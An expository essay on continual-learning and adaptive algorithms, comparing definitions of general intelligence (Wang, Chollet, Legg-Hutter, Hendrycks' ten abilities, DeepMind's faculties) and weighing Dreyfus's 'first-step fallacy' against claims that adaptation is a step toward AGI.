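In-context learning stores what the model learns only in the input. If someone types "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 8 →", a capable model will probably continue with 17, having picked up the rule "double it and add one" from the two examples. The model calculates its answer from everything in the input, so different examples could lead to a different answer. The effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the input. Hou and colleagues note that the input has a maximum length and that models use long inputs unevenly, so a fact in the middle of a very long document may have little effect.

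Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while the model is in use. In one version, the model predicts each next word as it reads a long text. The system checks the predictions against the text and uses the errors to update a small set of weights, which come to hold a compressed record of the text. Another version samples several answers to the same question, takes the majority answer as correct and rewards the model for agreeing with it. Neither version needs human labels, but if most of the sampled answers share a mistake, the second version reinforces it.

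A model can also do better on one question by searching longer or by comparing several attempts. Hou and colleagues do not count this as continual learning unless the system saves something that affects its later behaviour. The same criterion applies to test-time training. If the engineers restore the original weights after each document, the system adapts to each document but keeps none of those changes for the next.

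An agent here is a language model that takes actions, such as running code or using a website. Agents that write to a memory store what they learn outside the model. For example, an agent booking travel might find that a site rejects dates with the month first and save a note saying so. The next week, the software around the model finds the note and adds it to the input. The model's weights haven't changed, but the whole system now makes fewer mistakes. Some agents save working programs instead of notes. Voyager, for example, builds a library of code that it can reuse and combine.

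Such memories are easy to write, and people can easily read and correct them. But they depend on the software finding the right note and on the note being complete. Hou and colleagues describe cases in which an agent shortens its notes, loses the reason for an earlier improvement and then undoes that improvement. Changing the weights takes more work and the result is harder to inspect, but the model can recall what it learned without a search.

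Here are the answers to the four questions for each method.

| Method | What changes | When | Signal | What people still set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-weight filter | One weight | After deployment, at every measurement | Measured value | Input, target, learning rate, straight-line form |
| Self-play | All the network's weights | Before deployment | Game results and the search's choices | Rules, reward, network structure, search settings |
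| Meta-learning | Outer loop: starting weights or learning rates. Inner loop: weights for one task | Outer loop usually before deployment, inner loop on each new task | Labels or reward | Family of tasks, learning rates for both loops, examples per task |
| Replay | All the weights | Whenever a new task arrives | Labels or reward, from new and stored examples | Size of the store, choice of examples, mixture |
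| Elastic weight consolidation | All the weights, but important ones move less | Whenever a new task arrives | Labels or reward on the new task, plus the penalty | *λ*, network structure, often the boundaries between tasks |
| In-context learning | Only the input | During use, while the examples remain in the input | Examples and instructions in the input | Usually the examples, and everything about the model |
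| Test-time training | Some of the weights | During use | The incoming text or the model's own answers | Which weights can change, learning rate, when to reset them |
| Agent with a memory | An external memory | During use, often across sessions | Results of its actions, or its own assessment of them | Goal, tools, rules for saving and finding notes |

A self-play system needs no human examples but stops learning before deployment. The filter never stops learning, but someone must first choose what to measure. A funding call for "adaptive, self-learning" systems could support either, though they have very little in common.

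### Kriuk's adaptivity index

The fourth question could be answered by counting the decisions that people still have to make, as Boris Kriuk proposes in his 2026 book. He defines "artificial adaptive intelligence" as a stage between narrow and general AI. A system reaches this stage to the extent that it needs no hyperparameters set by people and still performs competitively across a diverse range of tasks. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone fixes before learning starts, such as a learning rate or the number of layers in a network.

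Kriuk then makes the definition less extreme. The system may have built-in constants if nobody has to change them between tasks. It must perform nearly as well as a system that experts tuned for the task, and it must reconfigure itself for each new task using what it can work out about that task. A large model that learned everything in advance and handled new tasks without adjusting would not qualify, however many tasks it could do.

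His adaptivity index is

*α* = (1 − *h*/*h*max) × *ρ*

Here *h* is the number of settings that people must choose to use the system on a typical task, *h*max is the number for an expertly tuned specialist system, and *ρ* is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and the new system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. A system that needs all 50 settings scores 0 even if it performs perfectly.

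The result for the same program depends heavily on which filter it is compared with. IDBD replaces the separate learning rates for 20 weights with one setting. Compared with a filter whose 20 rates an engineer chose by hand, the first factor is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. But most engineers would choose one rate for all the weights, and compared with that filter, the first factor is 1 − 1/1, or 0.

A designer can also hide settings. Software that searches for a good learning rate removes one decision, but someone must still choose the range to search and how long to run the search. Kriuk accepts this and argues that an honest count should include default values, the design of the network and the settings of the procedure that produced the system. Somebody also designed that procedure, which has settings of its own, so the count has no natural end. He would stop at choices that the whole research community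 shares, which is sensible, but people could still disagree about which choices those are.

In a later chapter, Kriuk gives another version of the index, a weighted average of how far the system chooses each setting for itself. This version handles partial automation better, but it leaves out performance. A system that chose all its own settings would get the highest score even if it chose them badly, so the score means little unless it is reported with a measure of performance.

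A more basic objection is that a system can need no tuning and still be narrow. Kriuk gives the example of a program that chooses its own step size and method but can solve only one kind of equation. It could score close to 1, because the index is relative to a chosen set of tasks. The definition requires a "diverse" range of tasks to prevent this, but the formula does not measure diversity. A rising index on a fixed set of tasks shows that the system needs less human help with those tasks. An index that stayed high as the set widened would be better evidence of growing generality.

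Kriuk also uses "narrow" in an unusual way. The word usually describes a system that handles a small range of tasks, but he calls a system narrow if people have to change it whenever its circumstances change. He therefore considers today's large language models mostly narrow, because people still write their prompts and fine-tune them. He agrees that these models cover an enormous range of tasks, which makes them far from narrow in the usual sense. Quoting his conclusion without his definition will make the models sound much less capable than he does.

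The book makes a conceptual argument and reports no new experiments. Many of its case studies are systems that Kriuk worked on. He does not claim that any existing system works without hyperparameters set by humans, and he says adaptivity alone would not be enough for AGI. He thinks AGI must also be able to form new abstractions, check its picture of the world against reality, and set its own goals.

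He does maintain that adaptivity is necessary, because a system that cannot adjust to changing tasks cannot be general. This conclusion follows from a definition like Voss's, but not from one based on performance alone.

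## Choosing a definition of general intelligence

Kriuk's argument that a general system must adapt shows that a definition can decide much of the question before anyone tests a system. Some definitions of general intelligence are almost entirely about adaptation. Under others, only results matter, whether a system gets them by learning or by other means. Still others include learning as one of several abilities, such as reasoning and vision. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is a step toward AGI.

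### Adaptation as the core

Wang defines intelligence as a general-purpose ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system with this ability has limited time and memory, stays open to new tasks, handles them in real time and learns from its own experience. "Insufficient knowledge" means that it does not know the best solution. If a program already has a method that always finds the best answer, and the computing power to run it, Wang would call its success ordinary computer science. An example is a route planner with a perfect map and time to compare every route. A courier needs intelligence in Wang's sense to get around a blocked street with an old map and only ten minutes.

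Wang accepts that an intelligent system will often do a job worse than a conventional program, because learning is useful only to a system that lacks something. He would build a general-purpose "child" and let it grow into a specialised adult. His definition is awkward for public claims because the child might rank above a program that already does hundreds of jobs, and few people would take "more intelligent" to mean that.

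Voss also puts learning first and is more specific about the kind. It must be autonomous, goal-directed, and adaptive, by which he means that it accumulates, connects with what the system has already learned, and adjusts to new goals as well as changing surroundings. The one-weight filter fails this test because it loses the old target when it learns the new one, and its goal never changes. Voss's list of requirements in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) includes learning step by step in real time and the ability to unlearn, without which a system would keep using outdated information such as last year's prices.

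Some AGI researchers rank learning systems by how general they are. At the lowest level, a program takes a few inputs and chooses among a few outputs, all picked in advance by its designer. At the next level, a system learns a single substantial task, such as assembling furniture, in a situation with features that nobody prepared it for. Higher levels add many such tasks, then varied situations, then unfamiliar environments. The house-price model would stay at the lowest level however long it kept learning.

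*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. A test of skill would rank them as equals, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. AlphaGo practised for the equivalent of hundreds of human years, so it looks much less impressive by this measure than by its results.

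Under this definition, a system is more intelligent the less experience it needs to master an unfamiliar task. Continual adjustment is not enough by itself. A controller that has corrected itself every second for ten years has still learned only one skill.

This definition guards against the easiest way to exaggerate progress, which is to train a system heavily on the test. It has also led to a set of tests, the ARC-AGI puzzles. But *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sets out a related criticism, that tests built around one class of puzzle may measure a talent for that class. Defenders reply that the puzzles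 are diverse and easy for people, so failure shows a real gap. Experience is also hard to measure, because a language model has trained on so much text that outsiders can't easily tell how new a task is to it.

### Definitions that count only results

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

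Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, meaning any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
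- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with *K* = 3 and a weight of 1/8, and a complicated one with *K* = 10 and a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complicated environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. An all-rounder that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one scores about 0.063, more than sixty times as much.

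Legg and Hutter draw the same conclusion about Deep Blue. They compare it with a very basic learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Deep Blue would easily beat this learner at chess, but the learner would pick up simple patterns in a huge number of other environments, so the learner has higher universal intelligence.

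The formula takes no account of how an agent works, so learning counts only through the reward it brings, which in practice is a lot. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that guess is right only 18% of the time, while a player who keeps count and switches to two is then right 81% of the time. An agent that does not know in advance which environment it is in collects more reward the sooner it finds out.

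Nobody can calculate the score, however. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run on without producing an answer, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. *K* can therefore only be approximated, and the score is a sum over infinitely many environments. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is not computable for the same reason.

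The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor to define intelligence. The weights also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expect that changing it would add at most a small, fixed number of bits to an environment's description, but ten extra bits would cut the environment's weight about a thousandfold. The formula is more useful for explaining why breadth matters than for ranking real products.

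Definitions based on economic value are much easier for the public to understand. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to "most economically valuable work", and Aguilera Briones describes the general form as doing such work at least as well as people and more cheaply. These definitions require learning only if the work does, as when an employee has to get to know a company's customers. A developer who replaced a fixed system with a better one every month might meet the definition without building anything that learns after deployment.

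An economic definition of AGI concerns something people will notice, but a machine can displace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, without matching their mental abilities. Someone also has to decide which occupations count, how much human supervision is allowed, and whether machines must actually have taken over the work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves economic value out of its definition because narrow products, such as the iPhone, can also earn a great deal. The paper mentions press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered treating AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit. Under that rule, a system could become AGI because its profits rose, without any change in its abilities.

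### Learning as one ability among several

In 2023 Google DeepMind presented "Levels of AGI", a grid that rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel summarise the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso. The language models of about 2024 reached only Emerging AGI, a rating that is now two years old.

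The grid lists learning in its column for general systems. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces that column as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". An adaptive controller could rise from Competent to Superhuman and remain in the narrow column, because the grid rates performance separately from breadth.

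The grid is less useful for detecting gradual progress in breadth because it has only two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of generality based on the number and diversity of tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* inserts a "broad" column between the original two. Without a change like these, a controller that learned to run ten kinds of machine instead of one might not move on the grid.

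Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the grid's general column with a list of abilities. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from over a century of statistical work on test results. It has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The scores for two OpenAI models were:

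| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

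The total score more than doubled in two years, but the storage score stayed at zero. The storage tests check whether a system can learn something and retain it. An evaluator might ask for the name of someone introduced yesterday, or expect the system to apply a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Both models had learned many facts in training, which count under general knowledge and retrieval, but neither could add to them in this way.

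The list has a separate entry for "adaptation" under reasoning, worth only 1%. Adaptation here means working out an unstated rule from feedback, as in a card-sorting test where the examiner says only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 also scored zero on this. The name is misleading if you want to assess an adaptive algorithm, because the ability closest to continual learning is storage.

Memory storage counts for ten percentage points of the total score in this framework. Giving GPT-5 perfect storage and changing nothing else would therefore raise its total from 57% to 67%, and a model with no storage could still reach 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a model would have a form of amnesia and be far less capable than its total suggests, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the score. Developers often make up for missing memory by giving a model very long inputs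 or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't treat them as equivalent to memory. Whether AGI needs learning that lasts is a separate dispute.

The abilities and sample questions are published, so this definition is easy to inspect and anyone can grade a newer model. Newer models need grading because Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and models have improved a great deal since. Two graders may give different scores, though, and the researchers call their equal weighting one of many possible choices. The examples are all in English, and physical skills are left out on purpose. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten abilities leave out six physical or sensory ones that are in the underlying human theory, so a robot could become much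 better at handling objects without gaining a point.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a rival list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored. It has ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Learning covers acquiring knowledge and skills, and memory covers keeping them. Memory also includes discarding outdated information, which agrees with Voss's requirement of unlearning. In a footnote, the researchers observe that many current systems learn only in training or from their input, and say that robust systems should also learn and retain new skills over time.

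Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on private tasks it has not seen, and giving the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report what share of those people the system beats on each faculty, rather than combine the faculties into one percentage, so a low score for learning would be visible even if the score for reasoning were high.

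The two frameworks could lead to different judgments of the booking agent that writes notes for itself. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, and they focus on what it achieves rather than how. Notes that reliably helped the agent the next week could therefore count as learning, although Burnell and colleagues also warn that a tool such as web search can spoil a memory test. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard retrieval from a database as a way to cover up a lack of memory.

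The DeepMind framework has no results for real systems yet, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say the largest gaps in available tests include learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon on the competition site Kaggle to build the missing tests.

### Three systems, four definitions

The first of three imaginary systems is an industrial controller that keeps a chemical reactor at the right temperature and adjusts its own settings every second. The second is a language model with fixed weights and no external memory that does a wide range of office work. The third can learn any mental task that a person can and never forgets one, but it needs a thousand times as much practice as a person does, and so far it has learned only bookkeeping.

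| Definition | Adaptive controller | Fixed language model | Slow learner that keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang: general-purpose adaptation | Fails: it adapts in real time but is not open to new tasks | Weak: only what it learns from its input counts, and that does not last | Strong on scope, weak on speed |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Very low: long experience, one skill | Depends on how well it handles unfamiliar tasks | Low: it needs far too much practice |
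| Economic: most valuable work | Fails: it does one task | Could pass if it does enough jobs well and cheaply | Fails today, but could pass after very long training |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities | Close to 0% | At most 90%, because storage is 0% | Low: a single meeting or story would not be enough for it to remember |

Of the three, the controller does worst, though it is the only one most engineers would call an adaptive algorithm. A faster correction rule would not help, because the obstacle under every definition is that the controller has only one task. The fixed model does best under the economic definition, where its inability to learn may not matter, and worst under Wang's.

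Wang and Chollet both care about what a system can learn, but they would judge the slow learner differently. Wang's measure covers the range of what a system learns as well as the speed, while Chollet's depends on how much experience each skill takes. The slow learner also does badly on the ten-ability score, despite its perfect retention, because the tests mostly give a system one chance to take something in.

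### Which definitions suit public claims

A definition that helps researchers think may be a poor basis for a minister or company to announce results. Aguilera Briones rates definitions on five criteria: whether competent people would agree on a test's outcome, and whether the definition requires breadth, is clear about autonomy, names a precise comparison group and keeps a stable meaning over time. No definition gets the top rating on all five. The ten-ability score and Chollet's definition do best, with the top rating on testing, breadth and comparison group. The Levels grid is strong on breadth and autonomy, and the economic definition is middling throughout. Because one person did all the rating, it is better used as a list of points to check than as a ranking.

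Aguilera Briones also tested the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a loose performance definition could support it, though newer models might now do better under the others. The definitions still differ in which tasks they require. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare machines with a well-educated adult, but they require all ten abilities, whereas the loose definition lets whoever makes the claim choose the tasks. Definitions also differ in whom they compare machines with. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition, under which AGI must perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest people. A system could meet a standard based on a well-educated adult years before it met theirs.

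It also matters who applies the definition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the kind of system their own definitions would classify. This does not make the definitions wrong, but it is a good reason for an independent third party to audit the tests and results, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang avoid choosing a definition by arguing that policy should depend on specific dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level virology, and not on an unspecified AGI threshold. They point out that an AI system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI to some people because it cannot fold clothes. This approach is sensible for safety rules, but it does not help determine whether adaptive algorithms lead toward general intelligence.

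The most useful definitions for assessing the claim are those under which adaptation could turn out not to help. Wang's and Voss's definitions rule out that possibility from the start. Under an economic definition, the result alone doesn't show how much, if at all, learning contributed. The ten-ability score allows claims that could prove false, such as that a new learning method raises the storage score above zero without lowering any of the other nine.

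## What counts as a step toward general intelligence

People use "a step toward" for at least five different relations between a piece of work and a goal, and a result that establishes one of them may not establish the others. For example, if a new learning method raised a model's storage score from 0 to 10% and left its other nine abilities unchanged, the method's developers would probably call this a step toward AGI.

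| What "a step toward AGI" means | What would confirm it for adaptive learning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary part: no system can be generally intelligent without it | Systems that do not adapt keep failing some required task, and no workaround helps | One system that meets the chosen definition without adapting |
| Sufficient if improved: more of the same leads all the way | Better versions learn a steadily wider range of tasks with no new ingredient | A limit that stays put however much the method improves |
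| A cause: it leads to later work that gets there | A traceable line from the method to the system that succeeds | A successful system that owes the method nothing |
| Less left to do | An important problem drops off an agreed list, and no harder one replaces it | The remaining work stays the same or grows |
| Evidence: the goal looks more reachable than before | A result that is much likelier if the claim is true than if it is false | A result that is about as likely either way |

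Calling adaptation "a necessary part" of AGI is a weak claim, because something can be necessary for AGI without being a step toward it. Any AGI running on a computer will need electricity, but nobody reports a new power station as a step toward AGI. Demonstrations of adaptation can't establish that it is necessary either, because that evidence has to come from systems that don't adapt. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) argues for necessity from examples such as a robot that has learned to cook and must find the utensils in a new kitchen without forgetting how to cook. The paper does not count in-context learning as a solution, because it makes no permanent change to the model. But under a definition of AGI that counts only results, a robot that read a note about the kitchen drawers every morning could be a counterexample.

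When a minister announces a step, most people probably take it to mean "sufficient if improved". Kriuk comes close to this reading when he calls adaptive AI "the road itself" between narrow and general intelligence, although he doesn't think adaptivity alone is enough. The imaginary storage method clearly isn't a step in this sense, since storage is worth only ten points of the total. The one-weight filter isn't either, because a better correction rule would not help it learn a curve.

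A technology can more easily count as a step toward AGI if it only has to help cause later progress. Chips designed for video games helped make today's large models possible, so they arguably contributed to progress toward AGI, though designing them required no understanding of intelligence. Adaptive algorithms could count as a step in the same way, but nobody can check this until the later work succeeds.

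Anyone who claims that less work remains before AGI needs a list of the unsolved problems and an estimate of how hard each one is. If ten problems separated current systems from AGI, and nine would take a year each while the tenth would take ninety, solving one of the easy problems would shorten the list by a tenth but reduce the work by only about 1%.

An experiment with an adaptive system can provide evidence that general intelligence is achievable without bringing anyone closer to achieving it. That evidence can still be valuable because it gives researchers a better reason to pursue the goal, even if engineers discard the system afterwards.

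### The first-step fallacy

The best-known objection to claims of this kind comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who took the name "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes Bar-Hillel's account of the first year of machine translation research, when researchers solved many problems so quickly that a working system seemed close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary.

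Bar-Hillel later generalised the point in a talk that Dreyfus quotes at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that getting a computer to do something a little, when it could not do it before, is a much smaller step than getting it to do it well. In his view, people who have managed the first step tend to assume that only technical work is left.

Dreyfus thought this was too generous. In Bar-Hillel's version, the researchers are heading in the right direction but have underestimated the distance. Dreyfus argued that to claim even an easy first step, they needed a reason to believe that further steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal. Without one, they might be making "strides in the opposite direction".

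Dreyfus's example was a group of programs that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had collected in a 1968 book. They stored knowledge as separate facts with rules for using them. Minsky thought great intelligence would need about a million facts, but he admitted that the programs worked best with exactly the facts they needed and would bog down as their files grew. Adding facts moved a program toward Minsky's target but made it worse at using them. Dreyfus reasoned that if people do not handle knowledge as a mass of isolated facts, progress at handling such facts may not be progress toward intelligence.

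Adaptive algorithms can go wrong in a similar way. Raising the learning rate of the one-weight filter makes it adjust to a new target sooner but also lose the old one sooner. An engineer who measured only the speed of adjustment would report progress while the filter got worse at keeping what it had learned.

Dreyfus's 1965 paper also contains the first version of the moon comparison. He described someone hypnotised by the moon who is inching up the last branches of a tree and resents anybody who shouts "Come down!" His brother Stuart, an engineer, later said that AI researchers' claims were like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing.

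A monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree is nearer the moon by less than a ten-millionth of the distance. The comparison is therefore consistent with an improvement in the measurement. But the monkey can climb no higher than the tree, and a rocket starts from the ground. In terms of the table, climbing leaves very slightly less distance to cover but could never be sufficient.

The paper's title comes from a second comparison, with alchemy. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an early AI anthology, had placed existing programs at the low end of a continuum of intelligence and argued that nobody had shown an insurmountable barrier between that point and human ability. Dreyfus rewrote their passage in the voice of a fifteenth-century alchemist hoping to turn base metals into gold. The alchemist could also have said truthfully that nobody had proved his goal impossible, but his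 method could not work.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists the idea that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum as the first of four fallacies. When people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they assume that the whole field is that much closer to general AI. Commentators called Deep Blue a first step, IBM said the same of its Watson system, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was called a "step toward general intelligence".

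Mitchell doubted that narrow and general ability lie on a continuum for two main reasons. One was common sense, which Dreyfus had also identified as the unexpected obstacle. The other was shortcut learning, in which a system picks up statistical patterns that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Such a system can score higher on its original task without learning anything more that transfers to another.

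She also blamed the vocabulary. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", which he called wishful mnemonics. He suggested renaming the routine "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Mitchell counts "learning" as another wishful mnemonic, because we expect people who have learned something to be able to use it in other settings, and machines often can't. McDermott's test works well on policy documents. Someone who reads "The system carries out G0034 after every measurement" will ask what G0034 does, but readers are less likely to ask what "self-learning" means.

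Mitchell's objection would still hold if all systems were scored on a single scale, because two systems can share a scale even if no amount of improvement would bring one to the other's score. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, scores every agent, including a chess program and a person. But a program that improves only at chess can never gain more than the weight the formula gives to chess.

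### Replies to the objection

Minsky's 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* divided the subject into problems that researchers could work on separately, so its steps did not have to lie on a continuum. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, lists the problems as search, three ways of controlling search (pattern recognition, learning and planning), and induction. On this view, a program for one narrow task can count as a step without anyone claiming that it is part of the way to a mind, because it tests a method of learning and any intelligent system will need one.

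Minsky defended the programs in his 1968 book in the same way. He wrote that they were steps toward ways of handling knowledge, and that their narrowness did not show a lack of progress toward generality. Dreyfus called this a new version of the fallacy. His criticism is fair to the extent that Minsky gave little reason to think the methods would work on a larger scale. But a narrow program can be a good test of a general method. AlphaZero, for example, was trained on three games with the same procedure.

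The weak point of Minsky's reply is its list of problems. If the list leaves out an important problem or divides the subject badly, researchers can solve several of the problems and be hardly any closer to the goal. Brooks observes that pattern recognition and learning, which Minsky treated as ways of controlling search, have since moved beyond it. Brooks suspects that his own list will also turn out to be wrong.

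Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, gave a different reply in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm might work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is impossible, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular algorithm is a step toward AI, which also needs a positive reason.

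Defenders can also argue that distance can only be judged afterwards, and the history of neural networks supports them. In 1960 Frank Rosenblatt published results from the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the weights of a simple artificial neuron. According to Brooks, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book on the limits of perceptrons effectively stopped work in the field for years. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams revived it with networks of several layers. Most researchers gave it up again about a decade later, and it returned after 2006 as deep learning. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, note that journalists' histories had portrayed Rosenblatt as a snake-oil salesman, and that his approach was by then attracting frustrated AI researchers.

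A sensible observer in 1975 could have called the perceptron a dead end and rule-based programs a step toward AI. By 1988 many would have reversed both judgments. The perceptron had not changed, but people had learned what could be developed from it.

This is a good reason not to dismiss adaptive algorithms just because today's examples are narrow, but it does not show that they are steps toward general intelligence, since the same argument could be used to defend any project, including alchemy. Brooks points out that controlled nuclear fusion had been described as forty years away for more than sixty years. A government that says only the future can judge its research cannot consistently claim progress now.

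The best reply to Dreyfus and Mitchell is that scaling up one method has produced very broad abilities. Developers trained language models on the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word, and with more data and computing power the same kind of model learned to write programs, summarise legal documents and explain physics. Kriuk argues that scale alone will not produce AGI, but still calls its record of covering many tasks "triumphant". GPT-3 was one of Mitchell's examples of a supposed first step, and its successors' scores on the ten abilities rose quickly, whereas Deep Blue's chess search led to no similar progress.

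So at least one skill that looked narrow led to much broader systems, which counts against the idea that narrow skills never do. Mitchell's warning about language still holds, because people had described Deep Blue and GPT-3 in almost the same words, and nobody could tell from those words which of them would lead to broader systems.

### Does the record refute Dreyfus?

In 1965 Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and called one of them "totally intractable" for digital computers. It included guessing riddles, translating natural language in context, and recognising varied and distorted patterns. He expected computers to have only slight success in another area, which included chess, Go and proofs in the harder parts of mathematics. Ordinary digital hardware now runs programs that do all of these things, many of them better than most people.

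Dreyfus was more accurate about timing. He was responding to Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

Dreyfus was also largely right about the method he was attacking, which was to write down the facts and rules of everyday life. Language models acquired their abilities by adjusting weights instead. By 1992 he had welcomed neural networks as an alternative to rules, but he still doubted that they would get far. He and his brother had suggested that a network might need a humanlike body, needs and emotions to generalise as people do. Today's broad models have none of these. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the models learned from vast amounts of text by people who had all three, which may be why the text was such a good substitute.

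Dreyfus was surprisingly favorable toward adaptive algorithms. In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he complained that networks trained on labelled examples depend on people to notice when their answers no longer fit. After the 1973 oil crisis, for example, even the human trainer might not have known the new right answers. He wanted a system that would learn by itself and change its responses as its environment changed. He called reinforcement learning "a small step in the right direction", almost the same phrase that people now use about self-learning algorithms and AGI.

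In the same sentence, however, he said that substantial progress was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. He saw three large obstacles:

- The system must respond sensibly to situations it has never met, and nobody knew how to make a network generalise as people do.
- It must work out which features of a situation matter. In his example, a baseball manager sends in a substitute who has a lower batting average than the player he replaces, but a better one in day games and a worse one against left-handed pitchers. More statistics would not settle which of these facts should decide. Keeping a record of every combination is no solution either, since 30 yes-or-no features already have more than a billion combinations.
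- Someone must write the rule that gives the reward. This is easy in a game and very hard for most of human life.

Dreyfus saw reinforcement learning as the "right direction" because people also learn most of their skills by trial and error. He did not expect it to be sufficient, so by his own 1972 standard it was at most a necessary part, or close to one.

Recent models gained their broad abilities mainly from training before release, after which developers usually froze the weights. This is a great success for self-learning if the term means learning without hand-written rules. If it means adapting after deployment, it deserves very little credit, because the systems with the greatest breadth were not the ones that kept changing. Kriuk thinks scale has delivered breadth, only part of the ability to adjust to new tasks without human help, and almost none of the ability to change the system's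 own structure. He compares scale to a "very long pier", which extends our reach without crossing the gap.

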